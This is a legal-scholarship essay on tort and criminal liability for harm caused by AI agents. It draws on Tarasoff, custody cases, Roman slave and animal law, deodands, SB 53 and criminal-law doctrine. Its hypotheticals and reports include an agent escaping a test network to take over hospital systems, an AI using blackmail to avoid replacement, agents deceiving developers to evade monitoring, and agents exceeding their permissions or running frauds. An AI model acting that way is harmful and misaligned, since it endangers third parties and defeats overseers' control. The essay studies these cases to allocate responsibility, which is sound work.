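In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him. They detained him briefly, decided he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her parents, and he killed her in October.

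Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that the relationship between therapist and patient was enough to create a duty to the victim. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the person at risk. That may mean warning that person or calling the police. The parents had no claim against the police because they had not shown a special relationship between the officers and Poddar.

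The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that the law expects only the skill of a reasonable professional. In any case, according to the complaint, these therapists had correctly predicted what Poddar would do.

Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue but would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predict violence. He doubted that the profession had any standards for making such predictions. In 1985 California's legislature went further, generally limiting therapists' liability to cases where the patient had told them of a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

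AI developers also find rare behavior hard to predict, so they could make the psychiatrists' argument. But a developer can run its model thousands of times under controlled conditions before anyone is at risk, which no therapist can do with a patient.

### Negligent supervision and entrustment

Claims for negligent hiring and supervision depend on what the employer knew or should have known about the employee. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed such a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The majority emphasized that the employee's past behavior should have alerted the bank to the risk of fraud. Ramakrishnan points out that the loss was purely financial, so under orthodox doctrine the claim should have failed, as the dissent argued. The decision could therefore help someone whose savings an AI agent has stolen.

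Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. A business does something similar when it gives an agent its credit card and administrator passwords after the agent has twice exceeded its instructions. This comparison gives deployers a reason to limit an agent's permissions even when they did not build the agent.

### The developer as custodian

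None of these rules literally covers an AI agent, because an agent is not a person. But suppose a developer leaves an agent running over a weekend on a sealed test network. In earlier tests, the agent had tried to obtain extra computing power. The engineers on duty silence the alarms and go home. The agent escapes the network and takes over a hospital's computers, the monitors in intensive care freeze, and a patient suffers brain damage.

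The developer had clearly taken charge of the agent, since it ran the agent on its own machines and could have shut it down. It also knew from its own tests that the agent had the dangerous tendency. It could have contained the agent if its engineers had done their job, much as the Borstal officers could have prevented the boys' escape by staying awake.

The harder question is whether the patient belongs to a foreseeable class of victims. The yachts were moored close to the island, but an agent on the internet can reach millions of computers in seconds. A court could consider which systems the agent could reach and had some reason to enter, rather than physical distance. An agent looking for computing power might enter a hospital's servers, but it might also enter almost anyone else's. American law may make this easier for the patient to establish, because section 41 requires reasonable care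 toward third parties without limiting the duty to people nearby.

The developer has less custody of an agent once customers use it. If the developer still runs the agent and can read its logs, the agent is like a prisoner on day release with an ankle monitor. The customer who chooses the agent's tasks and permissions is also partly in charge, so the developer and the customer might both owe a duty to control it.

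### Where the comparison breaks down

The developer trained the agent, whereas the Borstal officers did not make the boys into thieves. This should make the developer's duty stronger, but it also means the patient may not need the custody cases. The rule against liability for other people's acts protects bystanders who did nothing. A developer that builds an agent and runs it carelessly has itself created the danger, so the ordinary duty of care should be enough for physical injury. If the patient relies on the custody cases, she may have to prove a special relationship that an ordinary negligence claim would not require.

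The comparison is more useful in a claim against someone who did not create the danger, such as an outside tester who borrows the model and lets it escape. It also helps show what reasonable care involves, since prisons and hospitals have long experience of guarding people who may be trying to get out.

Another difference is that people have rights against their custodians. Lord Diplock noted that detaining the boys would itself have been a civil wrong without a statute allowing it, and the therapists in *Tarasoff* had to consider their patient's privacy. Under current law an AI agent has no such rights, so its developer may watch everything it does, confine it indefinitely or delete it. The developer therefore has fewer excuses for weak supervision than someone with custody of a person. Its main reason for giving the agent more freedom is to make it more useful.

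A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. A prison that releases someone by mistake can send the police after him, but anyone may have copied the weights within minutes. The developer has no continuing duty to control a model it can no longer control, so the victim would have to show that the release was careless. Lord Reid could imagine nothing more unreasonable than releasing the boys on an island at night with no provision for their welfare, because they would obviously steal. Publishing a model with a known tendency to steal is similar. Courts should closely examine the decision to publish, because otherwise companies could avoid the duty to supervise a model by publishing it.

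### Abungu on unpredictability

The developer in the hospital case would probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that the unpredictability of AI agents results from developers' own choices. Developers use very large neural networks because these perform better than simpler models whose reasoning people can follow. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own way to earn it. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them use that unpredictability as a defense.

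In an American negligence case, the judge may consider foreseeability in deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, and the jury then considers it in deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the injury was too remote. States differ most on duty. According to Abungu, Oregon's courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable, Iowa's begin with a similar presumption but may set it aside for policy reasons, and New York's look closely at the facts of each case.

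Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent moves an urgent heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer might win before trial by arguing that no reasonable developer could have anticipated this particular error. Under Abungu's proposal, judges deciding whether the developer owed a duty would treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. In states like Iowa, only extraordinary policy reasons, such as national security, could then defeat the duty. The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careful and whether the death was too remote from the developer's conduct.

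This argument is strongest where a simpler system would have worked. A hospital can schedule operations with a program that follows written rules, so using an opaque agent instead was a choice. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose assistant that way, and avoiding its unpredictability may mean not building it at all. Abungu could answer that building it is also a choice, and that an industry's common practice may still be careless.

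The reform would also help victims less than it first appears. Developers could no longer argue to the judge that the harm was unforeseeable, but they could still argue it to the jury. The reform also covers only personal injury, so it would not help someone defrauded by an agent.

### Ramakrishnan's two proposals

Ramakrishnan would fill that gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. He deliberately keeps the duty narrow. A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, for example, might make a developer liable for retiring a chatbot that users had grown attached to. A general duty not to enable fraud might apply to a programming teacher whose student later swindles people online.

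Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for holding developers to this duty. Many of them promised governments that they would guard against such behavior, and governments may have held back from regulating them partly for that reason. Courts have also created new torts before, such as invasion of privacy, when the law fell too far behind ordinary views of right and wrong. His closest precedent is the New York bank case. If a bank must supervise an employee when it should know that the employee might commit fraud, Ramakrishnan thinks the case against a developer is even stronger, because the developer made the agent rather than merely hiring it.

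He also suggests the duty might extend to some conduct that would not be an intentional tort. Suppose an agent keeps entering a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends a lot of money investigating. Tort law currently offers no remedy for this, but a federal computer-crime statute might forbid it if a person did it. A court could use that statute to define what the developer should have guarded against.

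His second proposal adapts the malfunction doctrine of product law, so that the victim of a clear malfunction could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He defines a malfunction in two ways, which courts could use separately or together. The first definition covers behavior that is closely comparable to human behavior and would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it. The second covers behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of users or outsiders.

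The heating agent that turned off the fan shows why a court might want both definitions. A caretaker who did the same to save gas would not have committed an intentional tort, so the first definition might not apply. The second would apply, because people clearly expect a heating program not to poison their guests.

The proposal would also help victims who cannot find an expert to testify. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the organizations that test models independently, and that those organizations need the developers' permission to do their work.

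Ramakrishnan's rule is more favorable to victims than the custody cases are. In *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Morris said that proof of an escape would not necessarily prove a lack of care, partly because Borstals deliberately trusted the boys. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's misconduct. He reasons that the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

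A third possibility is that no available test would have revealed the tendency. The more often this happens, the weaker the inference becomes. To address this, Ramakrishnan would let the developer try to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care. He also mentions a stronger version in which the developer must prove that it did. The choice between the two would matter most when nobody can explain what the model did.

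### Why a developer might prefer not to know

All these duties depend partly on what the defendant knew, so a company may decide that it is legally safer not to find out. The complaint in *Tarasoff* alleged that the head of psychiatry had ordered the psychologist's notes on Poddar destroyed. An AI developer can avoid creating such records by never testing its system for dangerous behavior.

Suppose a $2 million evaluation would reliably show whether an agent has a certain dangerous tendency. There is a 20 percent chance that it does, in which case it will cause $50 million of harm unless the developer spends $20 million on a fix. If the developer skips the evaluation, the victims have a 30 percent chance of proving the developer careless. If the developer finds the tendency and does nothing, they are certain to win.

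| Choice | Developer's expected cost | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | $3 million | $10 million |
| Evaluation, then a fix if needed | $6 million | $6 million |

The evaluation is worth doing, but a developer that cares only about money will skip it. Lord Reid dismissed a similar worry, that liability would make officials too cautious about trusting prisoners, by saying that British public servants were "made of sterner stuff". It is not safe to assume the same of companies competing to release the next model.

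Ramakrishnan notes that makers of consumer goods, cars and chemicals face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test their products or report dangers. He thinks the problem is especially serious for AI, because the companies have most of the expertise and society depends on them to discover the risks.

### Possible remedies

Courts already have a partial answer in constructive knowledge, which treats defendants as knowing what they should have known, as section 319 and *Tarasoff* both do. In the example, the developer would run the evaluation if skipping it raised the victims' chance of winning above 60 percent. But a court can treat the developer as knowing the result only if a reasonable developer would have run the evaluation. The victims will find that hard to prove if no competitor runs it, although courts can hold that a whole industry is careless. Actual knowledge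 would also remain more expensive than ignorance, because it can lead to punitive damages.

Legislatures could raise the cost of not investigating risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone after failing to investigate and disclose that type of harm, or after failing to hire credible independent evaluators. In the example, doubling the damages would raise the cost of skipping the evaluation to $6 million, the same as the cost of doing it, and tripling them would make the evaluation cheaper. He also suggests making directors and officers personally liable after some catastrophes, which could influence those who would otherwise expect the company's bankruptcy to be the worst outcome.

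Mandatory evaluation would leave companies no choice about whether to test. It works best for dangers that regulators already know about, because a company that has passed every required test still has little reason to look for new dangers. The testers would also need a legal right of access, so that they did not depend on the goodwill of the companies they were judging.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, instead requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, will carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This resembles Ramakrishnan's proposed duty, although SB 53 applies only to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than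 $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exception is helpful because developers can run such tests without having to report the deception they provoke.

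But the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so the reporting duty alone gives it a reason not to look. Only the Attorney General can sue for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The published framework would probably be more useful to victims. If a developer promised in it to monitor its agents around the clock and then left them unattended for a weekend, a jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

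Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove developers' incentive to avoid learning about their models' risks. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation of AI might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate these risks, and to give independent parties the power to enforce this before anyone is hurt.

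## Roman masters, slaves and forfeited objects

Under Roman law, a slaveholder's knowledge helped to determine whether his liability was limited, whereas for a custodian it helps to determine whether there is any liability at all. Writers on AI are interested in the Roman rules because a slave, like an AI agent, could make plans and do business but legally owned nothing to pay for damage with.

These rules belonged to a system that let people own other human beings. The lex Aquilia, a Roman statute on property damage, put slaves in the same category as cattle. Anyone who unlawfully killed a slave had to pay the owner the slave's highest value in the past year.

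### Paying or surrendering the wrongdoer

When a slave stole or damaged something, the victim sued the owner in a noxal action. The owner could either pay the damages or hand over the slave. Gaius, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook from the second century, explains that an owner should not lose more than the slave himself because of the slave's misdeed. If a slave worth 4,000 sesterces burned down a barn worth 10,000, the owner could limit his loss to 4,000 by giving up the slave. A father had the same choice about a son under his legal power.

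Liability followed the slave who did the harm. If the owner sold the slave before the victim sued, the victim sued the buyer, who had played no part in the harm. If the owner freed the slave, the victim sued the former slave directly.

An owner who had known about the wrong could not surrender the slave instead of paying damages. This rule appears in the Digest, a sixth-century collection of extracts from earlier jurists (English translation in Scott 1932, *The Digest or Pandects*). The jurist Ulpian wrote that if a slave killed somebody with the owner's knowledge, the owner owed full damages, as if he had done the killing himself. Paulus added that knowledge counted only if the owner could have prevented the act. For example, an owner who watched helplessly from the far bank of a river could still surrender the slave. An owner who had known did not regain the option by selling or freeing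 the slave afterward.

An owner also lost the option if he fraudulently got rid of the slave to avoid a lawsuit. But if the slave had run away, the owner was not liable while he could not produce him. That rule would suit a developer whose agent had escaped, but the English Animals Act's rule on lost animals would be better for the agent's victims.

The Digest also covers slaves who gave orders to other slaves. Suppose a slave captained a ship, and a sailor who was his own slave damaged cargo. The owner could surrender the sailor if he had acted alone, but if the captain had ordered the damage, the victim sued over the captain's conduct. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a similar chain of AI agents. A user asks one agent for a report on market trends, and it creates several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. A court following the Roman rule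 would attribute the copying to the first agent if that agent had ordered it.

### Animals and the goring ox

The Twelve Tables, a Roman code from about 451 BC, gave the owner of an animal the same choice between payment and surrender. According to Ulpian, the action covered damage that an animal did contrary to its nature. If a horse kicked somebody who was patting it, the owner had to pay or give up the horse. If it kicked because somebody had hurt it, that person was liable. If a driver overloaded a mule and the load fell on a passerby, the victim sued over the driver's carelessness.

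This action did not cover wild animals, because ferocity was natural to them. A bear's owner also lost title to it when it escaped, so he owed nothing under this action for any harm it did afterward. A separate edict partly filled the gap by making people who kept bears or lions near a public road pay for injuries the animals caused.

The Roman test would work badly for AI agents. If agents commonly find harmful shortcuts, then turning off a ventilation fan to cut a gas bill is in their nature, so the poisoned friend would have no claim.

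Chapter 21 of Exodus has a more useful rule. If an ox gored a person to death, the ox had to be stoned, but its owner went free. If the owner had been warned that the ox habitually gored and had not kept it in, he faced death too, although he might be allowed to pay a ransom. If one man's ox killed another's, the two men sold the living ox and split both the money and the carcass. An owner who had known that his ox gored had to replace the dead one.

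The first victim does better under the Exodus rule about two oxen than under the modern rule on dogs. When the two oxen were equally valuable, each owner bore half the loss, even though nobody had known of the danger. In the earlier example of an agent that poisons one person a day, the first ten victims lost $500,000 and had to prove negligence to recover any of it. If a legislature extended the Exodus rule to them, they would collect $250,000 without proving negligence.

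### The slave's fund

Many slaves traded with a peculium, a fund the slave managed but the owner legally owned. If a slave could not repay a loan, how much the lender could recover from the owner depended on the owner's part in the loan.

Suppose a slave called Stichus borrows 10,000 sesterces from Titius for his trade. The money is gone when the debt falls due. The fund contains 8,000, but Stichus owes his owner 5,000. The table applies the rules that Gaius gives.

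| The owner's part in the loan | What Titius can recover |
|---|---|
| He authorized it | 10,000 |
| He had appointed Stichus to run a shop, and the loan was for the shop | 10,000 |
| He did neither, but 5,000 of the loan went to repair his house | 8,000 |
| He only knew that Stichus was trading with the fund | 5,333 |
| None of these | 3,000 |

In the last row, the owner first deducts the 5,000 that Stichus owes him, which leaves 3,000 for Titius. In the third row, the owner must also return the benefit he received. If D is the debt, B the part that benefited the owner, P the fund and M what the slave owed the owner, the owner pays

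B + the smaller of (D − B) and (P − M).

Here that is 8,000, which is 5,000 plus the smaller of 5,000 and 3,000. The fourth row assumes that the whole fund was invested in the trade. An owner who knew about the trade lost his priority and had to share the 8,000 with Titius in proportion to their claims of 5,000 and 10,000.

An owner owed at most the amount of the slave's fund on the slave's contracts, and at most the slave's value for the slave's wrongs. This difference matters for AI because a lender could ask about the fund before lending, whereas someone whose barn the slave burned down had not chosen to deal with the slave.

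### The deodand

In England, an object or animal that caused a death could become a deodand, meaning a thing to be given to God. A coroner's jury decided which object or animal had caused the death and how much it was worth. The owner then forfeited it or its value to the Crown, or to a local lord who held the Crown's right.

Jurors had a lot of freedom. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, describes a man in Bedford who climbed a ladder to work on a church in 1272, went into the belfry after two pigeons and fell to his death. The jury made the ladder a deodand, valued at sixpence, although he had left it before he fell. The record also shows that a local prior was fined for taking the ladder without permission, and Kirton-Darling suspects the jury was informally punishing him. Officials could also abuse the rule for profit. In a case from Legal History Miscellany's *Carts,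 Ships, and Trains* (2020), a man drowned after losing his way in the dark, and a bishop's officials falsely blamed the money he was carrying so that the bishop could claim it.

The clearest rule was that an owner forfeited more if the object was moving. Lord Campbell, who wanted to abolish deodands, explained this in the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 24 February 1845 vol 77 cc1027-34*). If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary wagon, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the wagon was moving, the owner forfeited the wagon, the horses and the load. Even innocent owners forfeited their property, so Campbell would lose his sword if somebody took it without permission and killed a man with it.

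In the 1830s and 1840s, juries used deodands to punish careless railway companies. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train hit a landslide at Sonning and nine people died. The company had put the third-class coaches close to the engine, and the heavy goods behind crushed them. The jury imposed a deodand of £1,000. (Historians usually describe the railway cases as a revival, but Kirton-Darling cites research that found valuable deodands in eighteenth-century Yorkshire too.)

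Judges often threw these awards out. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, complained that they had rejected a £2,000 deodand that the Attorney General had advised him would stand. Campbell thought an angry coroner's jury was unfit to punish anybody, especially as the accused company was not on trial before it.

The money also did not always reach the bereaved. Some families received it as a favor, but they could not sue for the death. A father could claim compensation if a careless coach driver broke his son's leg, but not if the driver killed him. Campbell said he would not abolish deodands unless families gained the right to sue, because the threat of forfeiture at least made railway directors more careful.

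In 1846, Parliament passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which let relatives claim damages for a death. Another statute that year, reproduced in Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, ended from September 1 the forfeiture of things that had caused a death. A claim against the careless company thus replaced a penalty based on the thing it owned.

### Holmes on revenge

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture in *The Common Law* (1881), that all these rules began with a desire for revenge on whatever had done the harm. In his account, victims wanted the slave, the ox or the tree itself, and owners began to pay only to buy off that revenge. If so, Gaius had the history backward when he described surrender as a limit on what the owner owed.

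Holmes's best evidence is that the victim sued whoever owned the slave at the time of the lawsuit. If the Romans had blamed the owner for poor supervision, the victim would have sued the person in charge when the harm occurred. Holmes also noted that the Athenians banished stones and steel that had killed someone, and that King Alfred's laws gave a tree to the family of a man it had killed. He saw the same idea in shipping law. A court could seize and sell a ship to pay for a collision even when the ship was leased to somebody else and its owner had no control over it.

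Holmes rejected a rival theory that people originally seized the offending thing as security until somebody compensated them. He reasoned that stoning an ox or banishing an axe compensates nobody.

Later evidence makes his sequence less certain. The Laws of Hammurabi, which are older than Exodus but which archaeologists found only in 1901, make an owner who ignored a warning pay silver and do not punish the ox. Compensation therefore did not always develop out of revenge. The Assyriologist J. J. Finkelstein argued that the Israelites stoned the ox because an animal that killed a human being had violated the order of creation. Kirton-Darling reports that the historian Sutton thinks the deodand may have started as compensation, while another historian, MacCormack, thinks the evidence allows no definite conclusion.

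The disagreement affects whether surrender makes sense for AI. If its purpose was revenge, there is little reason to revive it, because few victims would be satisfied by owning the software that hurt them. If its purpose was compensation, surrendering a model is useful only if the victim can sell or use it. Holmes accepted that there can be good new reasons to keep an old rule, but he thought lawyers should examine those reasons.

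### Objections to borrowing from slavery

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should own robots and answer for what they do. She later regretted the title, because nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking the history of human slavery. The philosopher David Gunkel objects that treating humanlike machines as slaves could corrupt their owners, even if the machines feel nothing.

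Another problem is that the surviving rules come almost entirely from the slaveholders' side and show how owners and creditors divided losses among themselves. The jurist Celsus thought that the lex Aquilia excused a slave who did wrong on his owner's orders, because the owner would have put him to death for refusing. Owners relied on that fear and on the slave's hope of freedom, which he might eventually buy with his fund if he managed it well. An AI agent has no comparable reason to protect a fund unless its developer trains it to.

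The moral objection would be much stronger if some AI systems had interests of their own. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish legal persons created by law, such as companies, from human beings, who are legal persons because of what they are. Surrendering an AI system of the second kind would mean handing over a person. By the sixth century, Roman lawyers thought it inhuman to surrender children in this way, but they still allowed masters to surrender slaves.

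A lawyer who only wants a fund or a limit on liability can find both in company law, without borrowing from slavery.

### A digital peculium and electronic personality

In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo proposed a "digital peculium", mainly for contracts. A robot that trades on its owner's behalf would have its own fund. People who dealt with the robot would know how much they could collect, and its bad decisions could not ruin the owner.

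This would work fairly well for the agent that agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos. If the agent had had a public fund of 5,000 francs, the organizer could have checked it and asked the user to confirm anything larger. If the user had authorized the deal, he would owe the full price, as a Roman owner would have. Mukherjee and Chang also cite the peculium as a precedent, but only to show that the law can hold people responsible for the acts of someone who is not a legal person. They would have courts use an AI system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the choices people made about it, without giving the system personhood.

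In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would be responsible for the damage they caused. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. A Roman creditor always sued the slave's owner, even when the claim was limited to the fund the slave managed, whereas an electronic person would itself be the debtor. The victim might then have no human being or company to sue once the electronic person's money ran out.

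More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, arguing in part that it overestimated what robots could do. Bryson and two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had warned in 2017 that people could use such artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Alexander and colleagues report that AI systems are legally objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter, though they think this will lead to contradictions as some systems become more like people.

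### What surrendering a model would mean

A Roman owner who surrendered a slave lost the slave, whereas a developer that gives the victim a copy of a model's weights keeps the model. The developer loses only exclusive possession of it, and the victim may not have the computers to run it.

Surrendering a model would be a loss to the developer only if a court ordered it to hand over the weights and delete every copy it kept. It would be difficult to check that the developer had done so. The developer might also have used the model's outputs to train a successor with the same tendencies. If the developer had published the weights, surrender would be impossible.

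Other Roman rules would then cause trouble. Because liability follows the wrongdoer, a victim who accepted the model and used it would be liable to the next person it hurt. If it had hurt many people, under the Digest the first to win a judgment would get the model and the rest would get nothing. Under another rule, when several slaves stole together, the victim could recover only as much as if one free person had committed the theft. If a thousand copies of an agent jointly emptied a bank account, this rule would prevent the bank from collecting the penalty for theft a thousand times. That seems fair as long as the single award covers the whole loss.

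Destroying the model is more practical. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it trained on users' photos without proper consent. Such an order deprives a company of what it gained and can stop the model from doing more harm if nobody else has a copy. As with the stoning of the ox, the victim receives nothing, so the order is useful only in addition to damages.

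### Harms larger than the fund

An owner who can surrender a model instead of paying for the damage it causes has a reason to give dangerous jobs to cheap models. A model worth $100,000 can do $50 million of damage, and its owner would readily give it up. Its value may also collapse once people learn what it did.

Shipping law has the same problem when the surrendered vessel is worth little. Holmes describes an 1851 act of Congress that allowed shipowners to limit their liability by surrendering the vessel and the money due for its voyage. When the dive boat *Conception* burned off California in 2019, 34 people died. The owners asked a court to limit their liability to the value of the wreck, which was zero. Congress later removed this protection for owners of small passenger boats.

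A fixed fund avoids the collapse in value, but it can still be too small. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $20,000 safeguard would remove the danger. The expected harm is $100,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the owner's liability stops at a fund of $1 million, his expected loss is only

1/1,000 × $1 million = $1,000,

and he will not buy it. The fund would have to exceed $20 million before he did. Bankruptcy has the same effect on a company that cannot pay, but here the law would be protecting an owner who could.

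An advantage of Pagallo's fund is that money is available when a victim needs it, whereas a victim with an unlimited claim against a company with no assets collects nothing. A legislature could keep that advantage by requiring the fund and leaving the owner liable for any damages it doesn't cover. That would be close to compulsory insurance. Limiting the owner's liability is easier to defend for contracts, because the other party can refuse the deal or ask the owner for a guarantee.

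If a legislature does limit liability for injuries, it should copy the Roman exception for owners who knew of the wrong and could have prevented it. The 1851 act has a similar exception. The exception would need to be stricter for AI, because a developer could otherwise keep the limit by never testing its model. The legislature could allow a developer to rely on the limit only if it proves that it looked for the danger.

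## Criminal liability when the act was done by an AI

Roman law treated theft as a private wrong, for which the victim sued. Today the state prosecutes thieves and can imprison them. Because the consequences are serious, a prosecutor has to prove more than a victim suing for damages does.

Most serious crimes consist of a guilty act, such as taking someone's car, and mens rea, the mental state that the crime requires. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for state legislatures, lists four mental states. Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian. He acted purposely if he wanted to hit her, and knowingly if he was practically certain that he would. He was reckless if he knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it anyway, and negligent if he should have noticed that risk but did not. (The Code counts only gross departures from proper conduct as reckless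 or negligent, so a slip that loses a civil case may not be a crime.)

A defendant's mental state can decide a criminal case. Joseph Morissette took spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold them as scrap for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. In 1952 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he meant to steal.

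Tort law often imposes liability without requiring a guilty mind, as it does for keepers of wolves and for employers. But in a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the same person committed the guilty act and had the guilty mind. If the heating agent breaks into the gas company's computers to lower a bill, the software commits the act and no human intends it. Sometimes even the act is hard to identify. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of pricing programs that keep prices high without communicating, where the harm becomes visible only when thousands of small decisions are examined together.

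### Innocent agents

A person can commit a crime with somebody else's hands. If a man sends his six-year-old son into a shop to steal a watch, the man is the thief. If a woman hands a nurse a syringe of poison, says it is medicine and the nurse injects it, the woman is the murderer. The law calls the child and the nurse innocent agents. The doctrine has four conditions:

1. The agent does the act that the crime forbids.
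2. The agent is not guilty, because they are too young (under 10 in England), are insane or lack the required mental state.
3. Another person caused the agent to do it.
4. That person had the mens rea for the crime.

A person can be guilty of a crime even if it does not go according to plan. Krook cites the sixteenth-century case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, though his wife was innocent. In an English case from 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum for her baby and pretended it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's own five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder.

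Suppose a user tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account, and it does. The agent made the transfer but cannot be guilty, because it is not a legal person. The user caused the theft by asking for it, and he meant to steal. All four conditions hold, even if the agent found its own way into the account. The Model Penal Code's version of the rule refers to an innocent "person", which software is not, but a court could treat the agent as the user's tool. A federal statute avoids the problem by punishing anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself.

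Cases of misalignment don't meet the fourth condition. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds it running a pyramid scheme. The agent did the act and the request caused it, but neither the user nor the developer intended a fraud. A person is guilty of what an innocent agent does only if that person has a guilty mind.

Liability is harder to decide when the agent commits a crime the user did not ask for. Suppose a user asks for a theft, and the agent also blackmails a bank clerk. Krook, relying on a 1985 decision about human accomplices, would hold the user responsible for the blackmail if he foresaw it as a possibility. But in *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule, holding that foresight is only evidence of intention. A jury might therefore acquit the user of blackmail if he knew the agent could resort to it but did not want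 it to.

### Hallevy's three models

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three ways to assign criminal liability when an AI does the act. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in the New South Wales Bar's journal, *Bar News*, explains what each requires.

The first model, perpetration through another, treats the AI as an innocent agent. The prosecution must prove that the programmer or the user had the required mental state and used the AI to commit the crime. The main objection is that the model does not cover cases where an AI commits a crime because of something it learned, and nobody designed or told it to do so.

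Under the second model, programmers and users who work closely with the AI but do not intend any crime are liable if the crime was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. The idea comes from American accomplice law. If two men agree to beat somebody up and one of them kills the victim, the other may also be guilty of the killing.

The second man had at least agreed to a beating, but the heating agent's developer had not agreed to any crime. Convicting the developer of hacking because it should have foreseen the break-in would punish carelessness as if it were intent. American support for the doctrine has also weakened, and in 2018 California's legislature stopped prosecutors from using it to prove murder. Bar News compares the second model to criminal negligence. That reading is easier to defend, but it limits the model to the few crimes for which negligence is enough.

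Under the third model, direct liability, the AI itself is the criminal, and the prosecution must prove that it committed the act and had the required mental state. According to Bar News, Hallevy thinks this is possible because most AI algorithms can analyze what is permitted and what is forbidden. In *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019), Hallevy says that all three models fit within the current definitions of criminal law. That is doubtful for the third, since federal criminal law applies to a legal "person", which includes companies but not software.

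A legislature could change the definition, but it would still have to find a punishment. An AI could not pay a fine, and Bar News notes that destroying it is unlikely to work like a death penalty unless it has a will to live. Krook adds that if a court punished one copy, the user could start again in a new chat window. Punishing the whole model would penalize copies that had done nothing wrong.

The threat of deletion might influence some agents. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, an AI system used blackmail to try to avoid being replaced. But an agent like that might respond by hiding its crimes better.

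### AI agents that hire people

Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that AI agents do not need robots to commit physical crimes, because an agent with a credit card can hire people. The website RentAHuman already lets agents advertise jobs. In February 2026, one agent advertised for somebody to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

In Krook's pyramid scheme example, an AI agent hires freelancers to register a company, arrange its finances and organize meetings. Each job is ordinary, and no person knows the whole plan. This reverses the usual innocent-agent case, because people are carrying out the AI's plan and there may be no guilty person behind the AI.

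Under English law, a hired worker is an accomplice only if he knows the essential facts that make the plan a crime. Someone who rents a van for an AI agent is not guilty of the bank robbery that follows, but he may well be if the agent has mentioned that its user wants to rob a bank. Krook thinks a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately asks no questions might also be guilty.

An AI system can also encourage a crime without paying anybody. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. It replied, "That's very wise." Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021. Nobody at Replika had given that reply or intended the chatbot to give it. Krook thinks a human who had said the same would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts have treated even "oh goody" as enough encouragement.

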